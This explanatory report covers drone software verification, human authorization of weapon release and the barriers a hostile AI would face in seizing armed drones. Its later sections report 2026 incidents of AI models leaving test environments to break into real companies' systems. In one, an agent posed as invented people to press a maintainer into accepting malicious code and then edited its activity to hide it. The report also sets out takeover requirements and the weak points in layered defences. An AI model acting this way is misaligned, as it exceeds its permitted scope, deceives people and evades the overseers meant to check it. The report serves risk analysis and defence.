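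The researchers then gave the quadcopter a slightly more powerful processor and added a real-time operating system, which runs each task on schedule. They rewrote much of the flight control software and the code that communicates with the ground in a new programming language designed to prevent memory errors like the one above. After 16 months, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of this more trustworthy code and could do almost everything it did before, although only about 80% of its satellite-guided route-following worked.

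They proved that the software was free of memory errors and would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message. They also proved that every valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually affect the motors, so an attacker could not stop the software from acting on the crew's commands.

In the next phase they used seL4 to divide the computer that handled missions and communications into two separate compartments. One held the verified code for talking to the ground station, and the other ran the Linux operating system with unverified camera software. Boeing set up the Little Bird in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

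| Stage | What the attackers had | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rebuild | Six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and source code | Took over the quadcopter in flight |
| Phase 1 | Six weeks, all documents and source code, but only wireless access | Could not break into the quadcopter |
| Phase 2 | The same, plus administrator rights in the Linux compartment | Destroyed the camera software but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight |
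| Phase 3 | Malware in a camera or loaded by a maintenance worker | Could not make the Little Bird leave its permitted area |

The phase 2 test is the most impressive because the attackers did not have to find a way in. It suggests that a drone can carry an untrustworthy camera or app without letting whoever controls that camera or app steer the aircraft. The researchers had to verify only the software that kept the aircraft flying safely and the barrier around the rest.

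Fisher and colleagues managed the programme, so they had an interest in presenting it as a success, but they set out its limits. They assumed that the hardware worked correctly and, for the remote attacks, that nobody could physically reach the vehicle. The proofs did not cover jamming, because a message that never arrives cannot affect the motors.

The proofs would also not prevent an attacker from sending orders with a stolen key or through malware in the ground control station. In phase 3 the researchers added software that keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area. But if such software relies on GPS, false signals could lead the aircraft out of the area while its calculated position stays inside.

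Proofs can also fail because of more ordinary mistaken assumptions. In 2011 researchers reported 325 bugs found by feeding randomly generated programs to compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, either in a part the proof did not cover or in CompCert's description of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no errors in CompCert's verified core of the kind they found in every other compiler they tested.

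### Proofs written by AI

The main obstacle to wider use was labour. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would remove this obstacle, because a language model can safely make mistakes in a proof. The checker rejects any invalid step, and the model tries again.

By October 2026, Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. During the work, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 375 times as many as the seL4 proof.

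The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years shows how much human work AI can save, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof covers everything the microkernel is supposed to do. Claude proved that test programs built from the libraries finish without crashing, making a memory error or failing a built-in check, so a library could pass and still give a wrong answer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such programs and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

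Both projects verified the compiled code that the processor runs, so a faulty compiler cannot undermine the results. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published a week later, describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most laptops. This is closer to what a ground control station uses. Most small autopilots, including the one on the rebuilt HACMS quadcopter, use Arm processors, which need their own model.

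AI agents have also found bugs in a drone autopilot. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes how the agents studied three existing programs, decided what to prove and wrote the proofs with almost no human help. They produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems.

### From verified libraries to a verified weapon

A drone's software may use a verified library to unpack a map, but its own code controls how the map is used. That code also runs many tasks at once, such as reading sensors, adjusting motors and receiving orders. A proof has to cover every order in which these tasks might interrupt each other, which makes it much harder than a proof about a program that does one thing at a time.

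Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to choosing assumptions and writing specifications, which define correct behaviour. They work for a company that sells this service, but the flaws in open-source autopilots support their argument. The PX4 drone that displayed "hold" while flying on to its next waypoint did not crash or misuse memory, so a proof like those for the 123 libraries would not have revealed the fault. A specification would have had to state that a drone in "hold" stops moving towards the waypoint.

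For weapons, the specification may involve judgements that engineers cannot make alone. They could prove that a drone drops a bomb only after receiving an authenticated order. But to prove that it never drops one outside an approved area, they would have to assume that its position data has a certain accuracy, and an enemy may be able to make that assumption false.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but complains that people use the term for many different things, and notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs. A buyer told that a system is "verified" would need to know which properties the manufacturer has proved, for which version and under which assumptions.

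Any change to the software can invalidate a proof. Proof checkers can automatically rerun old proofs and show which ones no longer work, and AI could then repair them. This would suit armies that change their drones' software every few weeks, as long as units install exactly the version that passed.

Larger weapons change more slowly. Major American programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO, so many weapons will keep software that was not written to be formally verified. The Little Bird shows that engineers can retrofit a verified core to an existing aircraft and isolate the older software around it. DARPA says the HACMS tools are publicly available and that parts of the US government and industry have adopted them. However, there appears to be no public example of an armed drone in service whose complete control software, in the air and on the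 ground, has been formally verified.

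## Human authorization of weapon release

An armed drone with flawless software will still fire if it receives a valid order, so armed forces also require a person to approve the release of a weapon. They can impose this human authorization by rule, by technical means or by both. A technical barrier is harder to bypass, because an intruder who controls the right computer can ignore a rule.

### How a Reaper crew fires a missile

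When a Reaper supports troops on the ground, their commander decides whether to attack, and a trained controller passes the decision to the crew. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the exchange in *Close Air Support* (2019). The controller gives a standard briefing that includes the target's location, its elevation and the position of friendly troops. The crew repeats the most important details, and both sides describe what they can see to make sure they mean the same target. The controller then says "cleared hot", which permits one attack.

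Some approvals cover more than one attack. Under the loosest form of control, the controller says "cleared to engage" once, and the crew may then attack several times within set limits. The strictest form requires the controller to see both the aircraft and the target for every attack.

To fire a Hellfire, the pilot turns on the master arm switch and pulls the trigger. The sensor operator keeps the laser on the target, and the missile follows the reflected light. A missile fired from 8 km away takes roughly 25 seconds to arrive. If a child walks into view, the sensor operator may still have time to move the laser and steer the missile to empty ground.

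| Step | Who does it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing safety pins before take-off | Ground crew | A physical pin |
| Approving the target | Commander | Rules |
| Repeating the target's details | Crew and controller | Rules |
| Clearing the attack | Controller | Rules |
| Choosing a weapon and entering any coordinates | Crew | Software |
| Turning on the master arm | Pilot | A switch that software reads |
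| Pulling the trigger | Pilot | A switch that software reads |
| Releasing the missile | Stores management system | Software and a firing circuit |

Only the pilot links the clearance to the trigger. The controller speaks or types the clearance to the crew, and no public document describes equipment on the aircraft that checks for it. Malware in the ground control station that could produce valid arming and firing commands could therefore release a weapon without clearance. It would have to imitate both of the pilot's controls, and public documents do not show how difficult the Reaper's designers have made that.

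### Small attack drones and loitering munitions

A quadcopter with an explosive charge has no separate release, because the pilot attacks by flying it into the target. Some builders add a switch that arms the charge in flight, but once armed, the charge can go off on any hard contact. An officer may watch the video and approve the attack by radio, but this approval is again only a procedural rule.

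A loitering munition circles over an area until someone finds a target for it. With the American Switchblade 300, the operator watches the video, marks a target and can still call off the attack shortly before impact. Homing software lets such weapons finish an attack after jamming has cut the link, but the operator can then no longer cancel it. If a munition flying at 30 metres per second loses its link 600 metres from the target, nobody can call it off during the last 20 seconds. A person approved the attack, but the situation at the target may have changed since then.

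### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on this subject are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, classifies remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous.

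A homing munition also counts as semi-autonomous if its operators use it in a way that makes it likely to find only the targets they chose. They may choose a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, so it probably excludes a quadcopter that its pilot flies all the way to the target.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not always require a human decision for each strike, because a commander can exercise that judgment when deciding where, when and against what to activate a weapon, which may then choose its own targets. The Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate levels", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons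 Rules* (2026).

Lawfare describes a different misunderstanding, common even inside the Pentagon, that the directive bans certain weapons. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive instead requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before they enter service. Weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against incoming objects are exempt if an operator supervises them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive both approvals in cases of urgent military need.

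The cybersecurity provisions also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Designers must include cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that an intruder could cause. Testers must check repeatedly that the weapon withstands cyberattacks, and any AI in it must resist spoofing. The directive's list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain, so it covers nearly every kind of attack described so far. The directive does not specify how to protect the weapon, so a designer could comply without requiring a separate cryptographic proof for each release.

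A weapon must also stop or request new instructions from its operator if it cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area. This would limit the damage from a stray weapon, unless false navigation signals had caused it to miscalculate its position.

The 2012 version of the directive explicitly prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version omits that sentence, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the same limit.

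Whether a weapon is defined as semi-autonomous depends on what its owners intend it to do, not on what it can do. According to Just Security, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". If only a software setting makes such a weapon wait for an operator, an intruder who changed that setting would not need to forge an order to fire.

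### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive did not change in 2025. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 that the directive be updated within 90 days and then reviewed every year. The memorandum does not specify how the rules on human judgment should change, but it directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially alter military AI systems without the government's knowledge and approval.

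The deadline was 3 September. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still treated the 2023 version as current in *Winning by the Rules*. It is unclear whether a new version has taken effect since.

The order followed a dispute over who sets limits on the use of AI models. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed suppliers of the models to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March, as the Arms Control Association reports.

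Congress may make the requirements more specific. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence law that would require ways to intervene in or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. The draft would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. These records could help investigators tell an intrusion from a malfunction. Manual control would help only if the operator's link still worked and the intruder had not taken it over.

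The Pentagon's test office would have to check that weapons work against adversaries who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Three ways authorization can fail

An attacker may send a weapon an order that nobody approved by inserting a command after the human authorization step. The closest documented cases involve steering or shutting down a drone. Testers in the HACMS programme took over a quadcopter in flight, and Ukrainian operators have sent false commands that stop the motors of Russian drones. GAO also described testers who took control of operators' terminals in an unnamed weapon system. No public account describes an outsider using such access to release a weapon.

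On 29 July 1967, an electrical surge launched a rocket from a parked fighter on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal without a human decision to fire. The resulting fire and explosions killed 134 people. Crews had relaxed some safety steps to save time. To cause such a launch from a drone, an attacker would need to reach its weapon circuits and send commands they accept. Requiring authenticated commands helps prevent this, unless the attacker works from inside the station that authenticates them.

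A person may also approve a strike based on false pictures, data or orders. In December 2001 an American controller in Afghanistan changed the battery in his GPS device, which then displayed his position instead of the target's. He passed on those coordinates, and a B-52 dropped a guided bomb on them, killing three American soldiers and several Afghan allies. Repeating the coordinates could not have revealed the mistake, because everyone had the same wrong ones.

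An attacker who changed coordinates in a targeting system could cause the same result. There appears to be no public case of a drone crew firing because an intruder had planted a false target or order. Hackers came closest when they put Ukrainian flags on the maps in Russia's Groza app, but they did not try to hide the change, and nobody has reported that it led to a strike.

Sources can agree and still be wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls a 2009 firefight in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemies were approaching. He authorized his men to fire, and two American soldiers were wounded. No attacker had falsified anything. To produce such agreement, an attacker would have to deceive several independent sources, or one system that combines them.

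Finally, a one-way attack drone needs no further human approval after takeoff, so an attacker only has to redirect it. The closest case is the drone that hit a Latvian oil depot in May 2026, if Russian spoofing diverted it, as Lithuania alleged. There is no evidence that anyone chose the depot as the target.

In a 2021 report, a United Nations panel described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that were used to hunt retreating fighters in Libya and could attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that any drone had selected a target without an operator, and it did not allege hacking. The Air Force said a widely repeated 2023 story about a simulated drone killing its operator described a thought experiment, so the story is not evidence of unauthorized weapon release either.

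In June 2026, US Senator Gallego's office published questions to Hegseth, including whether the Pentagon had assessed attempts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons. Gallego was concerned that such incidents could make the United States lose access to bases and airspace in allied countries.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links on nuclear weapons are an example of technically enforced approval. These coded locks keep a warhead from detonating until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them in June 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft. The soldiers who guarded or carried a weapon did not have the code, which higher command would send with the order to use the weapon.

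Later versions disable themselves after a few wrong attempts. If a lock has a six-digit code and allows five attempts, the chance of guessing correctly is

5 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 200,000

Designers also bury the lock deep inside the weapon, so anyone who tries to get around it is likely to ruin the warhead.

With a coded lock, the commander's approval includes a code that the weapon needs in order to work. An intruder who controlled every computer at an air base still could not use the weapon without finding that code. A Reaper pilot, by contrast, can turn on the master arm switch without receiving anything from the commander.

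A lock does not help if the person who holds the code is deceived, since a president who believes a false warning can send a genuine code. The code must also be secret. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the Air Force had for years set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, but the Air Force denied it.

Few conventional weapons have an equivalent of the codes that unlock nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are few, their use would be extraordinary, and one unauthorized explosion could kill hundreds of thousands of people. An army at war may fire thousands of conventional weapons in a day, often within seconds of seeing a target. A truck travelling at 60 km/h moves about 170 metres in ten seconds, so a short wait for a code could mean a miss. If jamming blocked the code, troops under attack could not fire their weapons.

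In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (2014), written after Islamic State captured American equipment in Iraq, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain argued that at least some heavy conventional weapons should have a remote kill switch. The switch would make stolen weapons less useful, but an enemy who learned how to trigger it could disable weapons still held by their rightful owner. A lock that needs a code to open does not create this danger, although the weapon stays locked if the code cannot get through.

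A drone could be designed to release a weapon only after receiving two authenticated messages, one from the crew and one from a commander at another site. The commander's message would specify the target area and an expiry time. Malware in the ground control station could then produce only the crew's message. This arrangement would need a second set of keys and a connection to the commander, and it would suit a planned strike better than an ambush. No public document shows that the Reaper uses this arrangement.

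### How people treat a machine's recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and give too little weight to other evidence. Two deadly examples involved American Patriot missile batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly was probably not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry found that their training had not prepared them well to recognise false alarms. It concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

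On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). An officer ordered launchers to be made ready against what appeared to be a ballistic missile, intending only to prepare for a decision on whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software. It estimated that there had been about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Suppose that a system detects every missile but also mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. For each real missile there would be 0.4 false alarms, and the share of alarms that were false would be

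0.4 ÷ (1 + 0.4) ≈ 29%

An operator who trusted a system with such a low error rate would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied the problem experimentally in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a supposed human analyst and others from a supposed AI system, which the researchers described as either more or less competent. Participants could then change their answers.

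People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, people's confidence in their own ability and how the adviser was described also affected their choices. A crew given a brief introduction to AI could therefore trust it more than a crew given no training, although the experiment did not test training directly.

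The participants were members of the public looking at pictures. They had no crew or commander, and no lives were at stake. The experiment is good evidence that knowledge affects trust, but it does not show how often a trained drone crew would approve a false target. Military training could reduce the bias or strengthen it, as with the Patriot crews.

People also make fatal mistakes when the machine's data are correct. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. Removing the machine's recommendation would not have prevented that error.

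### What human checks can still do

A person can use knowledge that a system lacks. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five approaching American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly reported a false alarm. A forged warning of a more plausible attack would have been harder to reject, but an attacker cannot always know what an experienced officer will find implausible.

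The protection is strongest when the second person has a separate source of information. A controller who can see the target directly may notice that the drone's altered video shows the wrong building, but a second officer watching the same video probably will not.

Someone also has to be free to object to a strike. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts had watched a driver for about eight hours and mistaken him for a bomber. The Air Force's inspector general blamed communication errors and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret what one sees to fit what one already believes. He recommended that a separate group challenge the evidence before such a strike.

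Even imperfect checks make a large attack harder to conceal. Suppose an attacker tries to make ten crews fire at false targets, and each crew has a 30% chance of noticing the deception. If the crews judge independently, the chance that none of them notices is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

If one crew notices the deception, it can warn the others. The deception would be much more likely to go unnoticed if all ten crews relied on the same falsified map.

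Approval also takes time, which limits how quickly an attacker could cause weapons to be released. If 50 crews each need ten minutes to confirm a target and fire one weapon, an attacker who deceived every crew could cause at most 300 releases an hour. This limit would not apply to malware that inserted commands after the human step, or to an attack on weapons that need no approval after launch.

Ramos wants people to keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, but he thinks AI might have helped him in 2009 by pointing out contradictions between his sources. Such software would give an officer a reason to stop, but it would need its own access to the original data, because a program that received only the falsified version would find no contradictions.

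## What a hostile AI would have to do

Suppose a hostile AI has network access, strong hacking ability and enough computing power to run on. It has no body and, at the start, no soldiers or other helpers. No army has put it in charge of weapons, so it has to break into them.

People who use AI for hacking are a separate danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of capable AI hackers would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Such people could carry a transmitter to the front or bribe a technician, while an AI on its own would first have to find someone willing to do so.

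### Five requirements for seizing armed drones

To seize a fleet, the AI would have to steer the drones and fire their weapons for long enough to matter.

| Requirement | What it means for a drone fleet | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A way into a computer that can influence the drones | No connection, or no flaw to exploit |
| Lasting presence | Staying there through restarts, updates and key changes | Rebuilding computers from clean copies |
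| Valid commands | Orders that the drones and their weapon circuits accept | Keys that another site holds |
| Armed and fuelled vehicles | Drones that people have already prepared | Empty tanks and bomb racks |
| Continued operation after discovery | Keeping control while the owners try to stop it | Cutting links or power, or shooting drones down |

An AI could in principle meet the first three requirements from a data centre on another continent. For the fourth, it would need people to refuel the aircraft and attach the weapons. Suppose an air force has 100 Reapers, of which 15 are flying with four missiles each. An AI that seized all 15 would have 60 missiles, and the last aircraft would run out of fuel within 27 hours. The other 85 would stay on the ground until people prepared them.

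An army may own thousands of small attack drones, but most are stored in boxes without charged batteries. Those in the air will land or explode within minutes.

Drones that turn on their owners are also easy to notice. The owners can switch off ground control stations, ask the satellite operator to cut the link or send fighters. In September 2009 an American F-15E shot down a Reaper over Afghanistan after its crew had lost control of it. To keep the fleet, an AI would have to defeat all of these responses, and the satellite company and the fighter squadron use different equipment. Cutting the link may not stop a Reaper, however, because it then follows its stored route, which the AI may have changed beforehand.

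### What AI can do on test networks

The best public evidence of current AI hacking ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a well-secured company network and took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models found a way in without human help, although the designers had not planted one. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

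| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model may sometimes fail even though it succeeded in all 12 runs. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so the results are a poor guide to what the public can do with these models. But a hostile AI might not have such safeguards either.

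Zero Energy is an office network. The AI Security Institute's closest published test to a weapon is Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on computers that control physical equipment. The institute reported in April 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. A later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Cooling Tower had no active defences, and the models started with access to the network, whereas an attacker would first have to gain access to an isolated drone network.

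The same article tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or almost threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year, and the next two models did better still. The longest tasks take an expert only about 12 hours, so the task set has become too easy to measure the best models properly.

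### Real systems that AI models entered

In 2026 four developers disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models were supposed to attack only simulated targets.

OpenAI was the first to report such an incident, on 21 July. Its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The news prompted Anthropic to check more than 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found. In one, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of these belonged to a security company, and Claude then entered that company's systems. In the third,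 Claude broke into another company's application. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, while gathering records for an outside review. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

ABC News reported Meta's case on 6 August (*Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, reportedly without taking any information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

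No public account describes an AI seizing a weapon, and none of these companies has reported that its models entered a weapon or a military network. This is fairly good evidence about the tests they searched, but weaker evidence about anything else. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, and an armed force that found an AI in its networks might keep quiet about it, although a stolen drone in flight would be harder to hide than a copied database.

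The disclosures also do not describe a hostile AI. Anthropic found that its models pursued only the exercises they had been given and did not hide what they did. They misread or disregarded signs that their targets were real and carried on when this could cause harm. In a simulated repeat of the malicious software case, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The incidents are good evidence of ability and recklessness, but not of a plan against people. Still, after the 80% result, Anthropic has reason to worry about what a model with worse aims would do.

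### Speed, scale and false identities

AI makes the search for flaws faster and cheaper. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before. AI has also found flaws in open-source autopilots and weaknesses in cryptographic methods. The ordinary office and support computers around a drone operation may be its most exposed parts, because they most resemble the networks in these tests.

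Armed forces can take months or years to repair a known flaw, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took less than a day. Its low cost matters as much as its speed. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs, while the same money might employ five skilled hackers for a year. Not all the runs would be equally useful, because copies of one model are likely to try similar ideas and miss the same flaws.

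AI can also impersonate people. In late July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute discovered that models it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report*, there were 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of them involved Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

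The maintainer refused. The AI Security Institute said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The incident also limits how far Anthropic's finding about concealment applies, because the same model did try to hide its actions here.

Supply-chain attacks matter for drones because drone software also depends on maintainers and suppliers. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. All the targets were simulated, so the result measures what the model would try but gives little evidence about whether a careful supplier would have stopped it.

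### Radio range, missing connections, loading and repair

Even an AI that was very good at hacking would need a transmitter near a drone to jam or spoof it directly. It could instead use the owner's antennas and satellites, which already reach the drone, but it would first have to break into the computers that control them.

A basic Shahed-136 has no command link to take over, and a drone controlled through an optical fibre has no radio link. An air gap would slow down even a very capable AI, because the AI would have to wait for someone to carry a drive across.

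Weapons also have to reach the aircraft. Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, told Rodriguez in an interview that logistics slow physical war down, while cyberwar already moves at machine speed. An AI might take over a ground control station in seconds, but it would still need people willing to reload a Reaper, which takes perhaps an hour.

The need for repairs limits how long a stolen fleet would last. Reapers need technicians, spare parts and new engines, and the AI's own computers need electricity, cooling and replacement chips. Someone who controls a power station therefore has leverage over the AI, unless it has spread to many sites.

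People could remove these limits by helping the AI for money, under threat or because they had been deceived. An AI posing as a commander could order a crew to load missiles, and the physical barrier would then depend on the crew checking its orders. Robots could eventually do the crew's work instead. The RAND Corporation's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025) warns that human-level AI combined with mobile, dexterous robots could create serious weaknesses across society, though it expects the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh the risks in many settings. A base where robots fuelled and armed the drones would lose one of its better protections, the need for human crews.

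### Disabling drones or misleading their owners

An AI that wanted to weaken an army, or to start a war, might not need to seize anything.

| Requirement | Seizing drones | Disabling them | Misleading their owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | To computers that command the drones | To any part the drones depend on | To information the owners trust |
| Lasting presence | For as long as it uses the drones | Until the damage is done | Until people act |
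| Valid commands | Needed | Often not needed | The crew sends them |
| Armed and fuelled vehicles | Needed | Not needed | The owners supply them |
| Operation after discovery | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Disabling is the easiest of the three and has the best record. The attackers who disabled Viasat's modems in 2022 did not need to stay in the network afterwards. After the Quantum Systems breach, the German military grounded its drones because of one malicious file that may never have reached an aircraft. An AI could exploit that caution by making a fleet look compromised, so that its owners would have to either ground it or fly drones they don't trust.

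Misleading the owners is harder but could do more damage, because they would supply everything the AI lacks. A crew that believes a false target is real will fuel the drone, arm it and send a properly authenticated order. But deceiving an army for weeks is much harder than deceiving one crew, because the AI would have to keep its false picture consistent with what pilots, soldiers and civilians on the ground could see.

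### Five barriers and one supplier

Suppose a hostile AI has to get past five barriers to fire a drone's weapons: the support network's defences, an air gap, the check on new software, authentication of commands and human authorization. Suppose too that it has a 20% chance of passing each. These odds are invented, but they help show how the barriers combine. If each barrier is independent of the others, the chance of passing all five is

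0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,100.

Now suppose that the first three barriers all depend on one software supplier. If the AI breaches that supplier, staff will carry a properly signed malicious update through the network and across the air gap, and the computers will install it. The three barriers then work like one. If the chance of breaching the supplier is also 20%, the chance of success is

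0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 1 in 125, which is 25 times higher. In general, if each barrier has a chance *p* of failing and *k* of them share a weakness, the overall chance rises by a factor of (1/p)^(k−1), here 5².

Strengthening a single barrier does not make up for this. If the owner halves the chance of getting past human authorization, the overall chance falls only from 0.008 to 0.004. To return the overall chance to 0.00032, the owner would have to cut the chance of getting past human authorization from 20% to 0.8%. Moving one of the three barriers to a different supplier would reduce the overall chance fivefold, to 0.0016, without strengthening any barrier.

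Guarding the supplier better helps, but the standard required is very high. Even if the AI had only a 1% chance of breaching the supplier, this route would succeed with probability

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0004

which is still more than the chance of passing the five barriers separately. The supplier would be 20 times harder to breach than any one barrier, and it would still be the best way in. One success could also affect every drone that uses the software.

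Repeated attempts widen the difference. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 3% with separate barriers and 55% with the shared supplier. Real attempts are not independent. An owner who detects an attack may repair the flaw or disconnect the network, and some barriers will stop the same attack every time.

Barriers can also fail together without sharing any software, because one AI attacks all of them and nobody knows how good it is. Suppose there is an even chance that it is strong and passes each barrier with probability 0.38, or weak and passes each with probability 0.02. The average for a single barrier is still 0.2, but the chance of passing all five is

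(0.38⁵ + 0.02⁵) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.004

or about 12 times the first figure. A list of barriers that each look fairly strong can therefore give too much comfort when the uncertainty about the attacker is large. Barriers of different kinds help, since an AI that is excellent at finding software flaws may be no better than anyone else at getting a missile loaded.

### The arguments over AI takeover

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) is the best-known argument that AI could take military hardware. Karnofsky argues that AI systems with the goal of defeating humanity could do so without being much cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. By his estimate, the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could recruit people, find computers that nobody can shut down and infiltrate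 other computers until they could disable or control most of the world's equipment. He also expects people to have given AI systems direct control of many robots and weapons by then.

The 2026 incidents support some of this, though they fall far short of an AI holding territory or a fleet. Anthropic's models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time and entered organisations that did not notice. In the British test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. But the models in Anthropic's first three cases did not copy themselves to outside computers, and the institute stopped its runs within an hour of the alert.

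What a hostile AI would have to do depends largely on whether AI already controls weapons by then, as Karnofsky expects. If it does, a hostile system starts with access and can issue valid commands, so three of the five barriers may never apply. If armies keep AI away from their weapons, a hostile system has to break in from outside, and the incidents provide little evidence about whether it could.

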